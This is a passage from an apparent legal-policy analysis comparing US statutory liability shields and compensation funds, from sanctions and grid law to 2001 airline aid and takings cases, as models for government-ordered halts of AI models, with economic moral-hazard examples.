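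European Union sanctions rules give firms less protection. They cover a firm that freezes or withholds funds and other resources in good faith, unless someone proves that it was negligent. In a dispute like Nayara's with Microsoft, a court applying that rule could ask whether Microsoft should have checked what the sanctions required before it cut off the refiner's email. An AI statute that used this standard would protect a developer that shut down a system in a hurry, but would also give the developer a reason to keep reviewing the shutdown.

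The discharge rule would fit a halt less well. A sanctioned customer's money stays in the blocked account, and the owner may get it back when the sanctions end, but a customer cut off from a model for 90 days never gets back the lost service. If a halt statute discharged the developer's "obligation" without defining it, the developer might claim that it no longer owed a refund either. Customers could reasonably answer that an order forbidding service does not forbid refunds, but a legislature could easily prevent the dispute by defining the term.

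The sanctions shield used to cover export controls too. The old export statute lapsed in 2001, and for the next 17 years the President kept the Commerce Department's rules in force under the emergency powers act. A firm that stopped a shipment to obey those rules could therefore cite the shield if its customer sued. In 2018 Congress gave the rules their own statute, the Export Control Reform Act. It provides for licenses, investigations and heavy penalties, but seems to have no clause protecting firms that obey from private suits.

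If customers had sued Anthropic over the June shutdown, it would have had one indirect argument for protection under the emergency powers act. The Commerce Department still cites that act, along with the 2018 Act, as authority for its rules on military intelligence users, and Secretary Lutnick gave a risk of diversion to such users as his reason for the order. Anthropic could have said it was relying on a direction under both laws. A judge might well have replied that the 2018 Act was enough to support the letter, and that Congress had left the liability shield out of that Act. Without a shield, Anthropic would have depended on its terms of service and general contract law.

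It is unclear whether Congress left the shield out deliberately. Export controls usually stop a sale before delivery, and exporters routinely make their contracts conditional on getting a license, so they may never have asked for a shield. An order that cuts off a service customers already use and pay for is a newer problem.

### Electricity and telephone orders

The power grid is a closer physical comparison, because the government may need a utility to shut something down within minutes. Under section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015, the President can declare a grid security emergency after, for example, a cyberattack or a severe solar storm. The Secretary of Energy can then order emergency measures without a hearing. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the Secretary can renew it.

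A utility does not commit a violation if obeying the order requires it to break a rule under the Federal Power Act or the grid's mandatory reliability standards. It loses this protection if it carries out the order with gross negligence, meaning an extreme lack of care. Under the same rule, a cloud provider told to switch off one training cluster would lose its protection if it cut power to a whole data center without checking which other customers were using it.

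The clause in section 215A excuses breaches of regulatory rules, but it does not expressly bar a suit by a factory that lost a day's production when the utility cut its power. The factory might still lose the suit, because the terms on which utilities sell electricity often limit such claims. But a legislature that copied section 215A into a halt statute would protect developers mainly from regulators, and customers could still bring contract claims.

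The Energy Department has mostly used Section 202(c), an older part of the same Act, to keep power plants running. Obeying such an order can mean breaking pollution limits. Virginia fined the power company Mirant for pollution from a plant in Alexandria operating under a federal order. In 2015 Congress provided that a company does not violate environmental law by doing what such an order makes necessary. Congress also limited orders that conflict with environmental law to renewable periods of 90 days, so the exemption is reviewed regularly.

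Both sections let companies recover their costs. After a grid security emergency, federal energy regulators must let companies recover substantial costs that they incurred prudently and could not otherwise get back. Under section 202(c), the regulators can set the payment if the parties fail to agree. In May 2025 the Energy Department ordered a Michigan utility, Consumers Energy, to keep open a coal plant about to close. The utility put the net cost at about $80 million by the end of September, and the regulators allowed it to recover such costs from electricity users across much of the Midwest. This works because people there have to buy electricity from the regional grid. An AI developer that raised its prices to cover the cost of a halt could lose customers to a rival that the government had not halted.

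Telephone law has both a shutdown power and a liability exemption, but the exemption covers a different kind of order. Under 47 U.S.C. § 606, the President can order carriers in wartime to give priority to communications that matter for national defense. A carrier that obeys is exempt from civil and criminal penalties, obligations and liabilities for giving that priority. Without the exemption, it might be liable for breaking the rule that carriers must treat customers equally.

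Later parts of the same section let the President close radio stations in a national emergency, and wire communication facilities in a war or under threat of war. The section's liability exemption does not mention closures. If the government takes over a station and uses it, the owner is entitled to just compensation, but an owner whose station is only closed has a weaker claim under the text. Congress wrote most of this section in the 1930s and 1940s and may not have considered a closed station's advertisers. A drafter who borrowed the shutdown power today would need to notice that the liability clause does not cover closures.

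### Surveillance directives

The strongest protection for technology companies comes from intelligence law. Under 50 U.S.C. § 1881a, usually called section 702, the government can direct communications providers, including cloud companies that store or process customers' data, to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad. No one can sue a provider for helping as a directive requires. The government pays for the help at the prevailing rate, and a provider that thinks a directive is unlawful can challenge it before a special surveillance court.

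This combination suits a halt quite well. Because the provider has somewhere to object, it is easier to justify barring everyone else from suing the provider. The payment would be harder to copy. Searching for messages has a rough market price, while a developer's losses from a 90-day halt could include lost customers and a delayed model, and the government would have to decide which losses to pay for.

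Congress has also granted this kind of protection after the fact. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, telephone companies allegedly gave the National Security Agency access to customers' communications without court orders. Customers began suing AT&T in January 2006, and dozens of suits followed against it and other companies. In 2008 Congress told courts to dismiss the suits if the Attorney General certified, for example, that the company had not helped at all, or that it had received a written request stating that the President had authorized the program and that the program had been found lawful. Judges could review whether substantial evidence supported the certificate but did not have to decide whether the surveillance had been legal.

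A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the cases in 2009, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity in December 2011. It rejected the customers' arguments that Congress had given the Attorney General too much power and had denied them due process. On the same day, it revived a separate suit against the government itself, so the immunity did not block every lawsuit. The Supreme Court declined to hear the customers' appeal in 2012, more than four years after Congress granted the immunity.

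Congress could therefore probably pass a law that retroactively protects a firm that had obeyed a halt order. The precedent is weaker for contract claims, though. The telephone customers were suing over their privacy, and many wanted damages fixed by statute. Business customers who had prepaid $200 million would argue that the money was already theirs and that cancelling their claim was a taking. The Tenth Circuit rejected a similar argument in the vaccine case *Dressen*, but Congress had passed the PREP Act long before that contract was signed.

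### A temporary shield for sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows private companies to monitor their own networks for attacks and to share technical details of threats with other firms and the government, and it protects companies that choose to do so. Courts must promptly dismiss any suit over monitoring or sharing that follows the Act's rules, which include removing personal information that the company knows is irrelevant. The liability clause has no exception for gross negligence. It also creates no duty to share, so a firm that shares nothing is no worse off than before.

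This is a useful template for requests to pause. An AI developer that agreed to suspend a model while officials investigated could get a lawsuit dismissed promptly, without first having to prove, as McDonnell Douglas did, that a request was really an order. But a developer could volunteer for a pause to get out of a losing contract, whereas a company seldom gains much by sending out malware warnings.

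Congress set the Act's protections to expire after ten years, and they lapsed on October 1, 2025, during a government shutdown. Congress restored them briefly that November, but they have since lapsed a second time, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A stopgap keeps them in place until December 11, 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want them extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Business groups hope to attach a ten-year renewal to the annual defense bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). But Sen. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, says a long renewal must include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's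 *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

Sharing that took place while the Act was in force stays protected after a lapse, but firms can't be sure that future sharing will be protected. This uncertainty would do more damage in AI, where a developer may sign a cloud contract for five years or more. If the protection might lapse in a few months over an unrelated dispute, the developer and its lenders would have to price the contract as though it didn't exist. Congress avoided this problem with section 707 by making the liability clause permanent while letting the powers to issue orders expire.

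### The shields compared

The table sets these laws side by side. "None" in the last column means that the shield itself comes with no payment.

| Law | Who can use it | Conduct | Claims it blocks | Main conditions | Costs repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 707 | Anyone, including firms whose suppliers obeyed | Acts and failures that result from compliance | Damages and penalties, chiefly claims by delayed customers | Order under the Act, even if later held invalid | None |
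| Sanctions law, 50 U.S.C. § 1702(a)(3) | Anyone | Obeying or relying on a sanctions rule or direction | Liability in any court | Good faith | None |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | Owners, operators and users of the grid | Emergency measures | Breaches of power regulations and environmental law | Necessary to comply; no gross negligence | Yes, if prudent and not otherwise recoverable |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Power companies under an order | Running plants or connecting lines | Breaches of environmental law | Necessary to comply | Regulators can set payment |
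| Telephone priority, 47 U.S.C. § 606(a) | Carriers | Giving defense traffic priority in wartime | Penalties and liabilities for giving priority | Presidential order | None |
| Surveillance, 50 U.S.C. § 1881a | Communications and cloud providers | Assisting with collection | All civil suits over the assistance | In accordance with a directive | Yes, at the prevailing rate |
| Surveillance immunity of 2008 | Firms sued over earlier assistance | Help given from 2001 to 2007 | All civil suits over the assistance | Attorney General's certificate | None |
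| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Private firms | Monitoring networks and sharing threat data | All civil suits over that conduct | Following the Act's rules | None |
| Export Control Reform Act | Nobody | None | None | None | None |

The laws that bar suits altogether mostly concern help given to the government, such as handing over data. Customers may object strongly to that help, but they usually keep the service they paid for. When obeying an order means failing to deliver, Congress has more often given firms a defense, as in section 707, or relief from regulators, as in the grid laws. The main exception is sanctions law, where the customer who loses out is often someone the government means to hurt. Customers who lost an AI service to a halt order would mostly be innocent, like Eastern's passengers, so these precedents support a defense with a good-faith rule more than a complete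 bar on suits.

### Whether the shields change what firms do

Congress has been willing to protect firms that obey orders, and appeals courts have enforced that protection against large and sympathetic claims. It is less clear whether the protection made any firm obey sooner, though lawmakers have usually assumed it did. According to the 1952 Senate report, Congress included section 707 "to encourage and assist people to comply", though the report acknowledged that ordinary contract law would cover many of the same cases. In 2007, the Senate Intelligence Committee argued that without retroactive immunity, telephone companies might refuse to cooperate in future. Neither committee compared firms that had protection with firms that did not.

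Testimony in Eastern's case suggests why the suppliers complied. The head of Menasco, which made landing gear, said it would have earned more by serving Douglas first, but he understood that military orders took priority by law. An executive at the engine maker Pratt & Whitney said his company gave in so that the government would not remove the priority rating from its commercial work. Another landing-gear company told McDonnell Douglas that it had no choice. The suppliers may also have known that section 707 would protect them, but the reason they gave was the government's power over them, not fear of lawsuits.

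In surveillance cases, immunity has not always determined whether firms cooperated. The telephone company Qwest reportedly refused to join the surveillance program after 2001 because it doubted that the requests were legal, while others allegedly took part with no assurance of the immunity they got in 2008. In 2007 Yahoo received directives under a temporary law that already barred suits against providers. It still challenged the directives in the surveillance court, arguing that they violated its users' constitutional rights, and complied in 2008 after the government sought fines of $250,000 a day. An AI developer that believes its model is safe may likewise object to a halt order even if the statute protects it from customers' suits.

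The lapse in the cyber-sharing law could offer a better test if someone counted how much threat information companies shared before October 2025, during the gap, and after Congress restored the protections. But companies that expected Congress to restore them within weeks had little reason to change how much they shared.

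## Who paid after earlier government halts

A compliance shield stops customers and business partners from suing, but it leaves them with their losses. The US government paid for such losses after some earlier halts but not others. It gave airlines $4.6 billion after grounding them in September 2001, because Congress chose to help them. The owners of gold mines that the government closed in 1942 got nothing, and the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not require the government to pay them. Unless Congress chooses to help, courts seldom make the government pay for a temporary ban.

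### The grounding of air traffic in 2001

At 9:25 a.m. on September 11, 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered all aviation in the United States to halt immediately, according to *Federal Express Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (D.C. Circuit, 2006). Most airports could reopen from September 13, but many passengers stayed away for months. On September 22, the President signed the *Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act* (U.S. Congress, 2001).

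The Act gave airlines up to $5 billion for direct losses from the grounding and incremental losses from the attacks through the end of 2001. Each airline received the smaller of its proven losses and its share of the money. The Act reserved $4.5 billion for passenger airlines and divided it in proportion to their capacity in August 2001, measured as seats flown multiplied by distance. An airline with 10% of the industry's capacity could therefore receive at most $450 million. Cargo airlines shared the other $500 million, mostly according to the weight they carried and the distance they carried it.

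Airlines that could not reasonably borrow elsewhere could also apply for federal guarantees on up to $10 billion of loans. A board led by the chairman of the Federal Reserve decided which airlines got guarantees and could demand shares in return. For two years, an airline with a guarantee could not give a raise to most employees who had earned more than $300,000 in 2000. The board guaranteed only about $1.6 billion of loans.

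The Act also capped what the airlines owed for deaths, injuries and damage caused by the crashes at the amount of their liability insurance. It had no separate rule for suits over canceled flights. Congress created a victims' fund with no fixed limit for people who were physically injured and for the families of the dead. An official called the special master set each award without considering whether anyone had been negligent, and subtracted life insurance and similar payments. Claimants gave up their right to sue for damages when they applied, before they knew what they would get. The fund paid about $7 billion to some 5,500 claimants.

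### Measuring the airlines' losses

The Department of Transportation compared each airline's actual results for the rest of 2001 with the forecast it had made before the September 11 attacks. GAO's *Aviation Assistance* (2004), a review by Congress's auditors, used hypothetical airlines to show how this could favor one over another. Suppose two airlines each take in $80 million and spend $110 million, and both had forecast their spending correctly. If one had forecast $100 million in revenue and the other $105 million, the first has lost $20 million and the second $25 million, so the more optimistic forecast adds $5 million to the loss. The department revised many forecasts to limit this effect but could not eliminate it.

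An airline could also lose compensation by saving money. In another of GAO's examples, two airlines each fall $80 million short of their revenue forecasts. One cuts its planned costs by 10% and can claim $35 million. The other cuts them by 5% and can claim $58 million. The department reasoned that an airline had not lost money it never spent, and that managers had a duty to shareholders to cut costs anyway. That is sensible accounting, but it gives more compensation to an airline that cuts less, unless its losses already exceed its compensation cap.

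FedEx fought this rule for years. It received just over $100 million in the first round, based on early estimates, but the department later decided that FedEx was entitled to just under $72 million. FedEx argued that some of its costs were below forecast for reasons unrelated to the attacks. The D.C. Circuit upheld the department's decision in January 2006. The court reasoned that nobody could know how an airline would have performed without September 11, so the department could presume that savings were connected to the attacks unless the airline proved otherwise.

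GAO's *Aviation Assistance* (2003) reports that the department generally refused to pay for the fall in the value of aircraft, which removed about $2 billion from the claims. A plane is worth less when it will earn less, and the department was already paying for lost earnings. The economy had also been slowing before the attacks. An AI developer's fall in market value raises the same two problems, which is a good reason to leave the $20 billion in the running example out of any fund.

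An AI halt would probably also follow a frightening incident, so customers might leave because of the incident as well as the order. The 2001 program covered losses from both causes, so it mostly avoided having to separate them. A fund that paid only for losses caused by an order would have to separate them, and it would also need a rule for customers who return. The department subtracted any gains an airline made later in the year from its losses during the grounding. Under the same rule, a developer whose sales rebounded after a halt would lose part of its claim.

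### What the auditors found

The Department of Transportation authorized $2.3 billion within six days of the Act's signing, according to its Office of Inspector General's *Air Carrier Compensation Claims* (2003). The department first paid each airline about half of its estimated compensation, then raised the total to 85%, and paid the rest after reviewing the airline's actual results. For the major airlines, that final review took an average of 16 days when the payment was based on the formula and 128 days when it was based on actual losses.

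By July 2003 the department had paid $4.6 billion. The 14 major airlines had claimed $5.6 billion and received $4.1 billion, or 73%. The Act limited each airline to its own share of the money. Of the 448 applicants that received money, 355 had lost more than their shares. GAO found that $363 million remained unspent because the other 93 had lost less than theirs, and the Act did not allow the leftover money to go to airlines with uncovered losses.

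The inspector general examined 19 smaller airlines and found that only three could support their claims. Eleven had included losses not directly related to September 11. One had claimed $14.6 million for bills that two partner airlines had failed to pay, though the expenses predated the attacks. Another had calculated its capacity from planned flights instead of actual ones. A third said someone had accidentally destroyed the documents behind its forecast. The auditors recommended cutting $45.9 million from claims of about $149 million, and by September 2003 the department had cut $28.5 million. These airlines are not a representative sample, because the department had requested most of the reviews after noticing something questionable. But their claims suggest that a fund for AI halts would need accountants who can tell whether a company wrote its forecast before or after the halt order.

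### Businesses that got nothing

Only airlines could claim the $5 billion. The Act gave no compensation to travel agents, airport shops or hotels, though they had lost customers for the same reason. The transportation secretary could extend some of the Act's insurance and liability protections to airlines' vendors and subcontractors. During the COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, the government gave $132 billion to airlines, airports, and aviation and other businesses, according to GAO's *Commercial Aviation* (2024).

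Air Pegasus, which ran a heliport in Washington, D.C., shows how a business could fall outside the program. It owned no helicopters and earned fees from those that landed there. When most of the country's airports reopened, the FAA kept the airspace above the heliport closed. Air Pegasus gave up the heliport in September 2002, with eight years left on its lease, and sued the government for taking its property.

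A heliport operator lost its claim for compensation in *Air Pegasus of D.C., Inc. v. United States* (Federal Circuit, 2005). The court reasoned that the FAA had restricted other people's helicopters, and that Air Pegasus had suffered only a "derivative injury". If the government orders a developer to stop but not its cloud provider, the provider is in much the same position as the heliport operator. So are a hospital that uses the developer's AI and the vendor that sold the hospital the software.

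### When a halt counts as a taking

If a halt order were a taking of private property, the Constitution would require the government to pay for it even if Congress had not created a fund. Under *Huntleigh USA Corporation v. United States* (Federal Circuit, 2008), the claimant must own something the law treats as property, which can include a contract, and the government must have interfered with it severely enough to amount to a taking.

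The government must usually compensate the owner when it seizes or occupies property, or when a regulation destroys all of the property's economic value. For lesser restrictions, courts weigh the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and how much it upset the owner's reasonable expectations when investing. Lawyers call these the *Penn Central* factors, after a 1978 case about a New York railroad terminal.

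Huntleigh screened passengers and baggage for about 75 airlines at about 35 airports. After September 11, Congress moved screening to a new federal agency, and Huntleigh's contracts ended. The law let the government take over screening firms' contracts and pay the firms, but the government did the work itself and paid Huntleigh nothing. The court found no taking, because the government had never taken over Huntleigh's contracts. The lower court also noted that the new law regulated the airlines, not Huntleigh, and that either side could already end most of the contracts with 30 to 90 days' notice.

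The closest precedent for a halted developer is the wartime closing of American gold mines. On October 8, 1942, the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to stop all work except the minimum needed to keep them safe and accessible, because it wanted the miners and their equipment for war work. Violators risked fines and prison, according to the Court of Claims' *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* (1956). The board kept the order in force until the summer of 1945.

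Most mine owners had missed the deadline for suing by 1952, when Congress waived it. Several then won in the Court of Claims, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). The Court held that the government had taken nothing, because it had not occupied the mines, used them or taken possession of their equipment. It also held that the waiver gave the owners a chance to sue but did not promise them any money. Justice Harlan dissented, pointing out that no other wartime order had required a lawful industry to shut down at such cost.

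A developer's idle chips would stay in its data center, or its cloud provider's, just as the gold stayed in the ground. The halt in the example lasts 90 days, while the mines were closed for more than two and a half years. The developer could reply that the Court excused the mine order partly because of the war, and that gold keeps its value underground while an AI model can become obsolete in months. These arguments are reasonable but would probably not be enough under *Penn Central*, since the developer could still use its chips for other work and sell the model again after the halt. It would have a much better claim if officials took control of the chips or ran the model themselves. In 1951 the Supreme Court required the government to compensate the owner of a coal mine it had seized to prevent a strike.

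### The pandemic cases

Most businesses that sued over COVID-19 closure orders also failed to show a taking. The Fifth Circuit, for example, rejected a tanning salon's claim over a seven-week closure ordered by a Mississippi city. Courts generally emphasized that the closures were temporary and protected public health. A government that halted a dangerous AI model would make the same argument.

In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped landlords from evicting tenants who had not paid rent, and the ban lasted nearly a year. Tenants still owed the rent, and Congress appropriated more than $46 billion to help them pay it. In August 2021 the Supreme Court let the ban end, finding that the CDC very probably lacked the power to impose it.

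A group of landlords sued for compensation over the CDC's eviction ban. The government argued that the ban could not be a taking because nobody had authorized the CDC to issue it. The Federal Circuit rejected this argument in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024), reasoning that the government can be liable when officials act in good faith within the general scope of their duties, even if they misread the law. Two of the three judges also held that the landlords had alleged a physical taking, because the ban forced them to keep tenants they had a right to evict.

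The full court declined to rehear the case on June 6, 2025, according to Duane Morris' *Landlords Can Pursue Takings Claims Against U.S. Government for COVID-Era Eviction Moratorium* (2025). The landlords still have to prove their claims, because the ruling only reversed an early dismissal. Other courts disagree about eviction bans. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar claim over Los Angeles's ban, and the Supreme Court declined to hear that case the same month.

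The physical-taking part of *Darby* would not help a developer much, because a halt order does not force it to let anyone occupy its property. The part about authority could matter more, because lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the power to issue its June 2026 order to Anthropic. If Anthropic had sued for compensation, the government could not have won just by admitting that the order was illegal. Anthropic would still have needed to show that a temporary ban on serving some users took its property.

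Judge Timothy Dyk, who dissented in *Darby*, warned that the "specter of takings liability" would change how agencies weigh their actions, as Law360's *Fed. Circ.'s Eviction Ban Ruling a Big Win for Landlords* reported. Officials could hesitate to halt a dangerous model if the order might cost the Treasury billions, but they may halt safe models too readily if they never have to consider the cost. Congress could reduce that hesitation by setting aside money for compensation, so that the agency issuing the order does not have to find it.

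### Funds that paid little or ran short

The PREP Act grants immunity from liability and compensates injured people through the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. By mid-2024, people had filed more than 13,000 claims over COVID-19 vaccines and other countermeasures. The program had decided about a quarter of them and paid fewer than 20. Claimants usually have one year to apply and must show with strong medical evidence that the product caused a serious injury or death. The program pays medical bills, part of lost wages and death benefits that other sources do not cover. Because it covers only physical injury, a similar program would pay almost nothing after an AI halt.

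The federal program for removing Chinese telephone equipment is much closer to a fund that compensates companies for halts. Congress decided that network equipment from Huawei and ZTE threatened national security, and in 2020 it created the program to reimburse carriers with no more than 10 million customers for removing, replacing and disposing of the equipment. The program did not cover revenue lost during the work.

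Congress appropriated $1.9 billion. The Federal Communications Commission, which runs the reimbursement program, approved costs of about $4.98 billion, leaving a shortfall of about $3.08 billion. It gave priority to carriers with two million customers or fewer, but in 2022 it could promise even them only about 39.5% of their approved costs. Some carriers warned that they might have to shut down parts of their networks, and others delayed the work, so the equipment that worried Congress stayed in use. In December 2024, Congress let the commission borrow the shortfall and repay it with money from auctioning radio frequencies.

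A developer that expects to recover only 40% of its costs can still stop serving a model within hours, since that takes no construction work. The shortfall would matter more if obeying the order were expensive, for example if a cloud provider had to rebuild its systems to separate a halted customer from the others.

### Choosing a design

The four programs differ in who could claim and what limited the payments.

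| Program | Who pays | Who may claim | What loss counts | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline compensation, 2001 | Taxpayers | Airlines | Shortfall against forecast, to the end of 2001 | $5 billion in total, and a share for each airline |
| September 11 victims' fund | Taxpayers | Injured people and families of the dead | Financial loss and suffering, less insurance | No fixed total |
| Countermeasures injury program | Taxpayers | People seriously injured, and survivors | Medical bills, lost wages and death | Limits on wages and death benefits |
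| Huawei and ZTE removal | Taxpayers, then spectrum auctions | Carriers with up to 10 million customers | Removal, replacement and disposal | $1.9 billion at first, later about $5 billion |

Taxpayer-funded compensation makes sense when a halt protects everybody, and it can arrive quickly if Congress has already appropriated the money. It is harder to defend when the developer's own carelessness led to the order, and a promise of payment may make developers less careful.

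A levy would put the cost on the industry. The older program for routine vaccines is funded this way, by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. In nuclear power, if an accident at one reactor costs more than its insurance covers, the owner of every large reactor must contribute afterward, up to a cap of more than $150 million per reactor. A similar rule would give AI developers a reason to care about each other's precautions. But only a few developers are large enough to contribute much, and the halted one might be short of cash when payment was due.

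Private insurers could charge careful developers less, if they knew how to recognize them. Insurers could also withdraw when firms needed them most. Before September 11, the major US airlines paid about $12 million a year for insurance against war and terrorism. Afterward the price rose to about $719 million, for less coverage. The FAA began insuring domestic flights itself and took on as much as $113 billion of risk, with about $194 million in its fund for paying claims. GAO reported that the agency thought a single claim could cost between $500 million and $4 billion. An AI halt would pose a similar problem for insurers, because one order could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. They would probably want the government to cover losses above some limit, as it has done for terrorism insurance since 2002.

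### Two funds applied to the 90-day halt

Suppose Congress copies the airline rules. It sets aside $150 million of taxpayers' money for firms that receive a halt order and measures their losses against their forecasts. The developer has to refund $200 million in customer prepayments that it had forecast as revenue. It also pays its $300 million cloud bill, but that was already in the forecast, so it does not add to the measured loss. If the developer rents out some of its idle chips for $60 million, its loss is $140 million, and the fund pays all of it. The hospital gets nothing because it received no order.

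Now suppose the statute also gives the developer an immunity broad enough to let it keep the customers' $200 million. The developer has then lost no revenue, so the fund owes it nothing. The customers have lost $200 million and can neither sue the developer nor apply to the fund. A legislature that adopts both an immunity and a fund therefore has to decide first who owes the refunds.

A second design would pay customers from a levy. Suppose AI developers together earn $100 billion a year and pay 0.2% of it, or $200 million, into a fund. After refunds and insurance, the fund covers 80% of each customer's documented losses above the first $50,000. It does not cover cloud bills or falls in share prices. The hospital would receive 80% of $4.95 million, or $3.96 million. If 1,000 business customers had each spent $150,000 switching to another model, each would receive $80,000. Including the hospital's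 payment, the total would be about $84 million, less than half of one year's levy.

The levy would cover a much smaller share of claims if many hospitals used the same software. With 100 hospitals in the same position, claims would total $476 million, and the fund could pay 42 percent of that. Each hospital would receive about $1.7 million, roughly a third of what it had lost. Congress could let the fund borrow against future levies, or have it pay hospitals before companies that had only spent money on switching.

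Hospitals might also need money before anyone knew how many claims there would be. If the fund advanced half of each estimated award, as the Transportation Department did in 2001, each hospital would get $1.98 million but might have to return about $300,000 once the other claims came in.

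## What economic models say about moral hazard

Economists first studied the moral hazard of government payments in the case of land. An owner who knows the government will pay for any buildings it demolishes has no reason to avoid building where a highway may go. By the same reasoning, a compliance shield would encourage some AI projects that do society more harm than good, and public compensation would encourage more of them. But a government that never pays may order too many halts, and a developer that owes its customers damages for every day of a halt may be better off defying the order.

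### Over-investment in land the government may take

The best-known result is from *The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984), which shows that paying no compensation is efficient, and paying full compensation is not, when the government's decision to take land does not depend on how the owner uses it. *Regulatory Takings* (Miceli and Segerson, 2011) gives a simple version of the model, which also applies to a regulation that bans a use of land without seizing it.

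The owner spends x on improvements, which make the land worth V(x). Each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. The government then takes the land with probability p, and the owner cannot recover the cost of the improvements. The improvements are useful only if the land is not taken, so the efficient x maximizes (1 − p)V(x) − x. An owner who expects no compensation chooses that amount. An owner who expects full compensation gets V(x) either way, and so maximizes V(x) − x, as if there were no risk of a taking.

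Suppose the chance of a taking is 50%, and improvements that cost x are worth V(x) = 20√x, both in millions of dollars. An owner who won't be compensated spends $25 million on improvements worth $100 million, for an average gain to society of $25 million. An owner who will be compensated spends $100 million on improvements worth $200 million, but they are lost half the time, so society's average gain is zero.

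In this model, compensation creates no moral hazard if the amount doesn't depend on how much the owner spent. A government could promise every AI developer $40 million in the event of a halt, whether it had spent $10 million or $10 billion on the halted system. But this would compensate few developers for anything close to what they had lost.

The result changes if owners can influence the government's decision. If officials hesitate to take valuable land, an owner who expects too little compensation will build more to deter them. An AI developer could similarly encourage hospitals to depend on its model. A shield would make this strategy cheaper, because the developer would owe the hospitals no damages if the halt came anyway. Blume and colleagues found that neither full nor zero compensation is generally efficient in such cases. Miceli and Segerson suggest paying what the land would have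 been worth if the owner had invested the efficient amount, which a court would have to estimate.

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, extended the argument from land to changes in law generally. Kaplow argued that the risk of the government changing a rule is much like any other business risk, and that markets seem to handle it more efficiently than government relief does. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, compared relief to flood aid, which leads people to build too much on flood plains. If the government may ban a product after learning that it is harmful, a manufacturer that expects no relief will invest less in products likely to turn out harmful, which is the effect society wants.

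Firms can also buy insurance, and an insurer can charge more to a customer that takes more risk. Kaplow (1989), in *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, showed in a formal model that relief is inefficient even when insurers cannot see everything their customers do. Suppose the best arrangement is for a firm to insure half of its possible loss. If the government offers to pay that half instead, the firm will buy private insurance for part of the other half, and neither the firm nor its insurer will worry about the half that taxpayers cover.

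In another 1984 article, Blume and Rubinfeld defended compensation as a kind of public insurance for owners who cannot easily bear a loss, since private insurance against takings is generally unavailable. Their argument would support paying a hospital or a small software vendor after a halt. It gives little reason to pay a large developer, because most shareholders in big companies own many other investments and can absorb a loss on one.

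These models mostly assume that the government is right about the danger. If officials halt a safe and useful model, the fear of uncompensated halts discourages work that society would want. Kaplow accepts this but argues that discouraging investment still does some good on average if officials are right more often than wrong.

### A project with a 50% chance of a halt

Suppose a developer can spend $30 million on a project that will earn $100 million unless the government halts it. The chance of a halt is 50%, and a halt would cost customers $60 million on top of any refunds. For simplicity, assume that customers pay what the service is worth to them and that a halt comes in time to prevent any other harm. The table shows the developer's profit in millions of dollars.

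| Rule | No halt | Halt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays customers' losses | 70 | −90 | −10 |
| Compliance shield | 70 | −30 | +20 |
| Shield and full compensation for lost revenue | 70 | 70 | +70 |

A developer that must pay its customers' losses expects to lose $10 million, so it drops the project. This is the right decision for society, because the project loses $10 million on average no matter who bears the loss. With a liability shield, the developer expects to make $20 million and goes ahead, while its customers expect to lose $30 million. If the government also replaces the lost revenue, the developer makes $70 million with or without a halt, and taxpayers expect to pay $50 million.

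The project would be worth doing if the chance of a halt were below about 44%. A shielded developer would go ahead if the chance were as high as 70%, and a fully compensated one would go ahead even if a halt were certain. The shield therefore creates moral hazard, but much less than compensation does, because a shielded developer still loses its own revenue in a halt.

Moral hazard also affects how careful the developer is. Suppose it could spend another $35 million on containing the model during tests, which would cut the chance of a halt from 50% to 20%. A halt costs the developer and its customers $160 million together, so the precaution saves them an average of $48 million and is worth buying. A developer that must pay its customers would buy it, and would then expect a profit of $3 million instead of a loss. A shielded developer would not, because the precaution saves only $30 million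 of its own revenue. Both would buy an equally effective precaution for $25 million. A fully compensated developer would not pay for any precaution just to avoid a halt.

### How far prices can correct the problem

Customers who know about the risk can protect themselves by insisting on a lower price. If they cannot sue, they expect to lose $30 million on average and will want a discount worth that much. Because they pay only when there is no halt, which is half of the time, the price has to fall from $100 million to $40 million. The shielded developer then spends $30 million to earn an average of $20 million, so it drops the project, just as it would without a shield.

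The same thing happens with land. A buyer who knows that the government may ban building on a plot offers less for it, and so has a weak claim to compensation if the ban comes. But as Miceli and Segerson explain, somebody owned the plot when the threat first became known, and that owner bore the loss. Similarly, customers who signed a three-year contract with a developer before Congress passed a shield would lose their right to sue without getting a discount. Congress could limit the shield to later contracts, but then most developers would be unprotected if a halt came in the first year or two.

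The correction also fails if the developer keeps the risk secret. Suppose its tests indicate a 50% chance of a halt, but customers think the chance is 10%. They would pay about $93 million, and the developer would expect a profit of nearly $17 million on a project that should not go ahead. Small customers may not ask for a discount even when the risk is public. Someone paying $20 a month for a chatbot is unlikely to study export controls and could not negotiate the price.

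People who have no contract with the developer cannot ask it for a discount to cover their losses. If $20 million of the $60 million loss falls on patients whose operations are delayed, customers will ask for a discount that covers only their own $40 million. The developer then breaks even, although the project still costs society $10 million on average. The hospital could in principle demand a lower price from its software vendor, and the vendor from the developer, but the hospital may not know which model the software uses.

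Prices do not correct for public compensation either, because taxpayers have no chance to negotiate a discount. If customers cut their payment to $40 million and the Treasury replaces that revenue after a halt, the developer receives $40 million in every case and makes a $10 million profit.

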